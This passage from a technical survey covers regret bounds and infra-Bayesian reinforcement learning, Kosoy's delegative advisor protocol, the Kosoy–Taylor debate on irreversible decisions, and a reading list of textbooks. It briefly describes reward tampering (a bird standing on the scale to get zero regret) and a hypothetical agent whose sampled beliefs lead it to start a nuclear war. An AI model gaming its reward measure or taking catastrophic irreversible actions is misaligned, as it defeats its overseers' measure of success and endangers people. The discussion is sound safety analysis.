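which holds when x is above 0.758. At γ = 0.999 it obeys every message up to the one that starts in round 256, so it pulls B until round 512 and has a regret of about 0.10. A more patient bird falls for more messages. As γ tends to 1, the regret stays between 0.06 and 0.11.

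None of the hypotheses contains a trap, because each promise concerns a fixed, finite stretch of rounds. The class is learnable and the bird learns it, but the class excludes the environment in which every message is a lie. Robust hypotheses don't remove the problem, because a prior can favour robust models in which nature must send messages and keep the promises in them.

The prior is contrived, and Matolcsi doubts that a prior favouring simple hypotheses would behave this way. A result from 2011 partly supports this doubt. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that Solomonoff's predictor learns a sequence's even bits if they are all the same, whatever the odd bits do. Their paper left open whether this holds when the even bits are noisy, and the result covers only prediction, where the agent can't be tempted by the promise of a later reward.

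### What the total leaves out

Even for environments inside the class, a regret bound combines all losses into one number. For two levers and a million rounds, the one-sided argument for UCB gives a robust regret of at most about 5,260. Those 5,260 portions could be lost evenly over the rounds or in one unbroken famine that kills the bird. The loss could also be an average over runs that includes about a 0.5% chance of earning nothing in a million rounds. High-probability bounds address this last case but not the famine.

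Rewards in [0, 1] also limit how bad one event can be. Suppose a catastrophe is as bad as losing 1,000 portions of seeds. Rescaling rewards from [−1000, 1] to [0, 1] multiplies the bound by 1,001, so it guarantees an average loss below one portion per round only after about 35 million rounds. By then, it allows a total loss equal to 35,000 catastrophes. If the event is worse than any finite loss, the range is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

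Every bound here takes the reward function r(a, o) as the right measure of success. So if a scale weighs the seeds to determine the reward, a bird that learns to stand on the scale has zero regret. Kosoy treats this as a separate problem. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes Physicalist Superimitation, a protocol it describes as hypothetical, for learning a user's values and acting on them.

Most of the bounds assume that there are no traps. HeavenHell and its opposite show why some assumption is needed. Weakening the goal to strong asymptotic optimality doesn't help, because Cohen and colleagues show that an agent that achieves it ends up destroyed or incapacitated. Episodic bounds, like PAC bounds without resets, don't count the loss from a trap that the learner has already entered.

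### Learning with an advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) allows traps, measures regret from the first step, and gives the agent an advisor. In each round the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the advisor chooses the action, and the agent sees both the choice and the next state. One of N hypotheses is true, and each consists of a finite Markov decision process and a description of how the advisor behaves in it.

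The advisor must be *ε-sane*, meaning that in every state it never takes an action that lowers the long-run value and takes an optimal action with probability above ε. A sane advisor always goes left in HeavenHell and always goes right in the opposite environment. The agent delegates once and ends up in heaven in either case, so a pair of environments that no policy can learn without an advisor becomes learnable.

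The general algorithm is a cautious form of posterior sampling. The agent draws a hypothesis and follows its optimal policy for an interval of about $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ rounds. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor would ever take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. After each observation, the agent discards hypotheses whose probability has fallen below a threshold η, which shrinks like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. Without this step, one improbable hypothesis could make the agent delegate forever.

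For N ≥ 2, A actions and γ close enough to 1, the regret under every hypothesis is below

$$C\Big(N^6\ln N\,\Big(\frac1\varepsilon+A\Big)(\bar t+1)\Big)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}.$$

Here C is an unspecified constant, and $\bar t$ measures how much reward the agent can lose from a non-fatal mistake, much as the bias span does. The number of delegations grows only like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, for a reason that resembles Russo and Van Roy's argument for Thompson sampling. The agent delegates only when the surviving hypotheses make different predictions about the advisor, so each delegation gives it information, and it can gain at most $\ln N$ units in total.

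With C = 1, ε = 0.1, A = 2 and $\bar t=10$, the bound falls below 1 at a horizon of about 6,000 rounds for two hypotheses and about 300 million for ten. Cutting the regret by a factor of ten takes a horizon 10,000 times longer, compared with 100 times for a √T bound. Always delegating wouldn't give a comparable guarantee. Every action in a bandit is safe, so an advisor that picks arms at random counts as sane, yet its regret per round never shrinks.

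The agent can still fall into a trap. It may discard the true hypothesis by chance, with probability at most η(N − 1), and then treat a fatal action as safe. At a horizon of 100 million rounds, η is on the order of 0.01.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The hypotheses must include the true environment and the true advisor, so this is a realizable result without credal sets. The advisor must also recognise every trap in every state the agent might reach. A comment under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes this as one stage in a plan to start with strong assumptions about the user and then weaken them. An earlier protocol required the best action to be the user's most likely one, and a later one, HTDL, makes a weaker assumption than ε-sanity.

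### Kosoy and Taylor on irreversible decisions

In 2018, Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, challenged both the advisor and the wider aim in the comments under Kosoy's post setting out the agenda. She asked how an advisor could judge an AI's plans without understanding them. For example, an advisor who knows nothing about nuclear reactors can't tell which step in building one is dangerous. Kosoy answered that the advisor would keep a diary of their reasoning as they worked. An AI that imitated the advisor at their best would keep such a diary too, and wouldn't build a reactor that it hadn't explained. Taylor thought that this amounted to asking for transparency. Kosoy agreed, but saw an advantage in getting transparency from the learning protocol instead of having to add it separately.

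The larger dispute was whether learning guarantees suit decisions a civilisation makes only once. Kosoy had suggested that people avoid traps mainly because their environment is favourable, in that it is hard for a small group to destroy everything, and billions of years of evolution never produced a gene that wiped out life. Perhaps one could formalise this as a sequence of increasingly strong learners, each inheriting enough knowledge to explore the next layer of reality safely.

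Taylor replied that people avoid traps by thinking. Nobody tested nuclear deterrence by trial and error, and banning ozone-destroying chemicals took science and policy that no individual could discover in a lifetime. Most species have gone extinct, so humanity's survival so far is not very reassuring. She thought asymptotic optimality suits bounded problems but can't apply to steering a civilisation. If an agent using posterior sampling gives 5% probability to a hypothesis on which nuclear war is beneficial, it has a 5% chance of starting a war each time it draws a hypothesis. Unless something else changes its beliefs, the chance that it has started a war exceeds one half after 14 draws. She preferred an agent that maximises expected utility under a well-chosen fixed prior.

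Kosoy objected to the fixed prior because it leaves success unexplained. A Bayesian agent that finds it plausible that lifting its left arm leads to hell will never lift it, so an agent that does well in this world needs more than a good average over imagined ones. Early experimenters with electricity couldn't have proved that they wouldn't destroy the world, and some optimism served them well. Taylor replied that evolution tries many simple priors and keeps those that work here, which explains how an animal got a good prior. But she conceded to Kosoy that we still need to explain why there is a simple prior that works in this universe for an agent with limited computation, and that Bayesianism doesn't explain it.

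Kosoy conjectured that the agent in the war example would discard the pro-war hypothesis early, because its initial policy would do badly under that hypothesis. HeavenHell supports Taylor here, since any learnable class has to leave out one of the two environments, and Kosoy had no principle for choosing which. Kosoy ended by saying that the question needed much more thought. Taylor objected only to the inference that an algorithm that is safe in a learnable class is safe to run in the real world, not to the research itself.

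### The first infra-Bayesian agent in code

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent stores a finite list of candidate models, each with a weight and an offset that records value already settled by past observations, and chooses the policy with the best worst case over the list. In four ordinary two-armed bandits, with a single model on the list, its curves matched those of a Bayesian agent exactly. This is consistent with the first section's test that one-member sets should give back the ordinary theory.

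The second experiment is a robust bandit in which the probability of reward lies in [0.3, 0.7] for arm 1 and [0.4, 0.8] for arm 2. The agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees a probability of at least 0.4. Its worst possible shortfall from the better arm is 0.3 a round, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always pulls arm 1. These figures follow from the intervals, and the simulation, which ran each agent once, only illustrates them. The classical baselines have priors concentrated on one corner of the allowed region, and Aryal and colleagues note that an agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

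The infra-Bayesian agent's choice to stay on arm 2 even if arm 1 keeps paying more has been described as correct, but the regret theorems suggest otherwise. If arm 1 pays with a constant probability of 0.7 and arm 2 with 0.4, UCB earns at least 6,870 in 10,000 rounds and the infra-Bayesian agent about 4,000. In exchange, UCB could finish below the guaranteed total of 4,000, but by at most about 430.

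In the third experiment, based on Newcomb's problem, a predictor reads the agent's policy and puts 10 dollars in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will leave a visible dollar behind. Leaving the dollar is best if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and the agent finds the best policy at every accuracy. The agent knows the whole set-up in advance, so it has nothing to learn.

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to safety. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better arm can also give −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky and prepares for the worse case. The baselines are Bayesian agents that have a prior for risk and either act greedily or use Thompson sampling.

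| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | greedy, prior for risk 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | greedy, prior for risk 1% | 65% | 610 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson, prior for risk 1% | 64.5% | 595 | 950 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | greedy, prior for risk 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

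Aryal and colleagues don't give the length of a run or the chance of a catastrophe per pull, but their numbers fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance. With those values, each pull of the higher-paying arm adds 9.6 to regret in a risky world, and each pull of the lower-paying arm adds 0.4 in a safe one. A median regret of 39.6 then means that in mostly safe worlds the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the lower-paying arm in 99 rounds out of 100. A greedy Bayesian agent that knows which arm pays more would avoid that arm whenever it puts the probability of risk above 4%. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage in the table therefore comes from giving the baseline a 1% prior on risk when the true probability is 99%. A baseline with a prior of one half would also have avoided the higher-paying arm.

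The agent can't discover that a world is safe, because it avoids the only arm that could reveal this. This happens because the safe and risky worlds are in one hypothesis. If they were separate hypotheses in a learnable class, then by claim (a) a sufficiently patient infra-Bayes-optimal agent would learn which one was true, but it would pull the dangerous arm some number of times in the process.

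Aryal and colleagues' paper contains no regret theorem, and all of its results are simulations or direct arithmetic. Its baselines don't include UCB, Exp3 or any algorithm from robust reinforcement learning. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows linearly with time.

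## Textbooks, courses and an order of reading

Anyone relying on the four claims needs to be able to follow regret proofs and sometimes repair them, as with the published proofs of claim (a). Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023) is a self-study course for people who want to understand or contribute to the research programme. Kosoy warns that many entries may not be the best sources on their topics, and admits to not having read all of them from cover to cover. Kosoy still uses the list with scholars at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and keeps it more or less up to date.

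### What Kosoy recommends

For bandits, Kosoy recommends the textbook by Lattimore and Szepesvári, "especially parts II, III, V, VIII". The alternative or complement is Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, especially sections 1, 2 and 5. Kosoy also lists Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's *Prediction, Learning and Games*, mostly for chapter 7 on repeated games, and Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, with Leike's thesis as a bonus.

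The reinforcement learning readings begin with a textbook by Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun, which Kosoy describes as a work in progress. Six papers follow, including the UCRL2 paper, one by Even-Dar and colleagues on POMDPs without resets, and the 2023 paper by Foster, Golowich and Han that introduced the constrained DEC.

A reader can check all four claims without much of the general mathematics on the list, including the lambda calculus, tree automata and category theory. The most useful entries are chapters 4 to 6 of Durrett's *Probability: Theory and Examples*, which include martingales, and chapter 2 of Cover and Thomas's *Elements of Information Theory*, which introduces KL divergence.

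### What the bandit chapters leave out

Lattimore and Szepesvári's book has eight parts and 38 chapters. Kosoy's four parts contain 17 of the chapters and about 217 of the 483 pages of text. They cover UCB, Exp3, contextual and linear bandits, partial monitoring and Markov decision processes.

Part IV, on lower bounds, is the most serious omission. Without it a reader can't check the negative half of claim (c), or judge whether an upper bound is far from the best possible. Some of the recommended parts also depend on it, because the lower bounds for linear bandits in chapters 24 and 25 and for Markov decision processes in section 38.7 all use the divergence decomposition, which the book introduces in part IV. Chapters 13 to 15, only 22 pages in total, are enough to fill the gap.

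The UCB proof in part II is hard to follow without part I, which contains Hoeffding's inequality and the decomposition of regret into gaps and pulls. Chapter 5, on concentration inequalities, is another 13 pages. A reader who studies the martingale chapters in Durrett carefully can skip most of the rest.

Part VII includes Bayesian bandits and Thompson sampling. Although the theory's agents are often Bayes-optimal, the proof of claim (a) uses nothing about bandits, so a reader can follow it without Part VII. That reader would miss the information-ratio argument and the background to posterior sampling, on which Kosoy's delegative algorithm is based. Chapters 34 and 36 cover both in 34 pages. Part VI, on convex analysis and mirror descent, is the easiest to skip, since Exp3 has a short proof that needs neither.

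The survey doesn't fill all the gaps. Section 2 proves the Lai-Robbins bound, but Exp3 and the √(KT) lower bound are in section 3, which Kosoy doesn't single out.

### Comparing the books

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) is the easiest of the bandit textbooks. Slivkins prefers elementary proofs to the strongest results, and a standard undergraduate course on algorithms is enough background. The book omits proofs for two topics a reader needs here, lower bounds for individual bandits and the LinUCB algorithm for linear contextual bandits. Chapter 9 covers bandits and games. Its first section is about guaranteeing the minimax value of a game, which is very close to the finite-arm half of claim (b).

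The two main texts on online convex optimization are Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019) and Elad Hazan's *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*. Orabona assumes no convex analysis and introduces it gradually, so the chapters should be read in order. The first seven are the core of a course. Hazan wrote his book for graduate students, with exercises in which they complete parts of the proofs. Both derive Exp3 (Orabona in section 9.1.1, Hazan in 6.2.1).

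| Book | Background | Exercises | Lower bounds | Environments with states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Szepesvári | calculus, basic analysis, some linear algebra | over 350, many with solutions | chapters 13–17, 24 and 25 | chapter 38 |
| Slivkins | undergraduate algorithms | in many chapters, with hints | chapter 2, partly without proofs | none |
| *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* | section 2 reviews learning theory | none | section 8 | sections 6, 7 and 9 |
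| *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* | graduate level | throughout | section 3.2 | none |
| Orabona | no convex analysis | in nearly every chapter | chapter 5 | none |

Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook is the best choice for a reader who wants only one book, because it has both the lower bounds and the exercises. It uses the notation of measure-theoretic probability, but explains it in a separate chapter and relies on no deep results. It also proves a regret bound for environments without resets, which is the setting of claim (d). Agarwal and colleagues' textbook concentrates on episodic and discounted problems, so it is a better source for modern reinforcement learning than for UCRL2.

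*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, a monograph by Dylan Foster and Alexander Rakhlin, is the natural preparation for claim (c). It introduces the DEC for bandits in section 5, extends it to general problems in section 7 and proves the lower bounds in section 8. This treatment covers only ordinary models, so readers still need Appel and Kosoy for the one-sided distance and the optimism bound. Foster and Rakhlin don't treat computational complexity systematically, and they cover adversarial environments and Bayesian methods only briefly. For a broader view they recommend several other books, including those by Slivkins and by Lattimore and Szepesvári on bandits and Hazan's on online learning.

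Orabona's chapter 13 could also help with Appel and Kosoy's paper. It derives learning algorithms from a coin-betting game, where a lower bound on the gambler's wealth becomes an upper bound on the learner's regret. The robust universal estimator uses its bettors' wealth in a similar way.

*An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is a newer textbook on universal agents that isn't on Kosoy's list. None of the four claims depends on this material. A reader who only wants the results on asymptotic optimality can go straight to Leike's thesis.

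### Editions and free copies

Lattimore and Szepesvári offer a free online copy of their book that matches the 2020 print edition except for its page numbers and corrected typos. Chapter 15 starts on page 170 in print and on page 197 in the 2021 online copy, so references should give chapters or sections.

The version matters more for Slivkins's book, because drafts from before its publication in November 2019 still circulate. The latest version found is from April 2024. Slivkins describes the online text as a revision of the published one, with many edits for accuracy, some new exercises and longer literature reviews.

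Orabona's notes are also free and have a foreword by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi dated June 2026. Hazan's free 2019 text has nine chapters, and a second edition came out in 2022.

### Courses, slides and posts

Lattimore's slides on reinforcement learning theory require only elementary probability, and the first of their three parts has eight numbered exercises on finite environments. Exercises 1 and 2 need corrections. In them, the reader proves that certain value functions are the unique fixed points of the Bellman operators, which compute the value of a state from the values of its successors. The slides swap the domains of the two kinds of value function. Uniqueness also fails unless we set the value of the final state to 0, because adding the same constant to every value gives another fixed point. The slides mostly cover learning in episodes, and Lattimore warns that average reward without resets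 "introduces a lot of technicalities".

In a few slides from winter 2026 for Stanford's CS234 course, Brunskill works through the textbook's Theorem 7.1 on UCB. The slides contain three slips that make a good test of understanding. The first, a wrong index for the best arm, is already noted in the file. The second is a line where each confidence bound *holds* with probability δ, when it should fail with probability at most δ. The third is in the proof by contradiction, where the score of arm i should be below the mean of the best arm, not below the mean of arm i. The agenda includes Thompson sampling, but the rest of the file is a guest lecture on value alignment.

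Kosoy calls the video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda, announced in October 2024, a complement to the list. Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment researchers followed in October 2025. Valko's *Projects* also links to Lattimore's course materials, which accompany the bandit textbook and include exercises and implementations.

The most direct route into the infra-Bayesian literature is a series of posts by Brittany Gelb. It starts with the motivation in May 2025, continues with the bird tutorial, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, and reaches credal sets in August 2025. The longer proofs are in separate posts. The comments are also worth reading. Gelb agreed with a commenter who pointed out that the tutorial wrongly derives the total-variation metric from the Euclidean norm, when it comes from half the sum of absolute differences.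 The compactness proof still holds because both metrics give the same notion of convergence.

### An order of reading with checkpoints

The order below starts with claim (a), which needs the least mathematics, and puts lower bounds before linear bandits. The last column gives the heading under which to find the relevant proof.

| Read | Then prove or solve | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* | Proposition 2, which is claim (a) for environments, without the gap in the published proof | Which classes of environments can be learned at all |
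| Lattimore and Szepesvári, chapters 4, 5 and 7 | Exercise 7.1 on averages of random length, then Theorem 7.1 for rewards with only a fixed conditional mean | The upper confidence bound algorithm |
| The same book, chapters 13–15 | the minimax lower bound in section 15.2, first for two arms | Why no algorithm can beat order √T |
| The same book, chapter 11, and Slivkins, section 9.1 | the Exp3 bound in section 11.4, then the finite-arm half of claim (b) | Exp3 and learning against an adversary; Bandits whose arms carry sets of probabilities |
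| Lattimore and Szepesvári, chapters 19, 20 and 24 | the elliptical potential lemma, then Kosoy and Pathak's $T^{2/3}$ bound | The upper confidence bound algorithm; Bandits whose arms carry sets of probabilities |
| Lattimore's slides, part one, then chapter 38 of the textbook | Exercises 3 and 6, then the UCRL2 bound | UCRL2 and learning in environments with states |
| *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, sections 5, 7 and 8 | the DEC of a two-armed bandit, then Appel and Kosoy's upper bound | The decision-estimation coefficient for robust models |
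| Gelb's post on credal sets, then Matolcsi's post on performance guarantees | that the bird fooled by alternating lights still learns every bandit | What a regret bound does not say about safety |

Exercise 7.1 comes early because it is easy to mistakenly treat the number of pulls as fixed in such proofs. Proving Theorem 7.1 with martingales from the start saves work later, since nature can change an arm's distribution in every robust bandit.

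Gelb's Proposition 3 turns every environment into a Markov decision process by treating each history as a state. A good extra question before the row on UCRL2 is why UCRL2 doesn't then learn every environment. Its bound needs finitely many states and a finite diameter, but there are infinitely many histories, and a learner can never return to a shorter one. HeavenHell and its opposite show that no other algorithm can learn every environment either.

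A reader is most likely to get stuck on the DEC row, because Foster and Rakhlin's monograph has no exercises. Working out the DEC for the example with levers A and B can serve as one, and it shows why Appel and Kosoy changed the regret term.

Readers who care about Bayesian guarantees can read chapters 34 and 36 of the textbook after the lower bounds. The matching checkpoint is the K/2 bound on the information ratio, given under "Thompson sampling and Bayesian regret".

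Few of these sources estimate the time needed. Lattimore and Szepesvári say most of their chapters should be readable in an afternoon, so the eleven chapters in the table should take about eleven afternoons, without exercises. Chapter 38 will probably take longer because it has 32 pages, while the average is about 13. Slivkins based each chapter on a week of a graduate course, and Hazan allows one or two weeks of classes per chapter.
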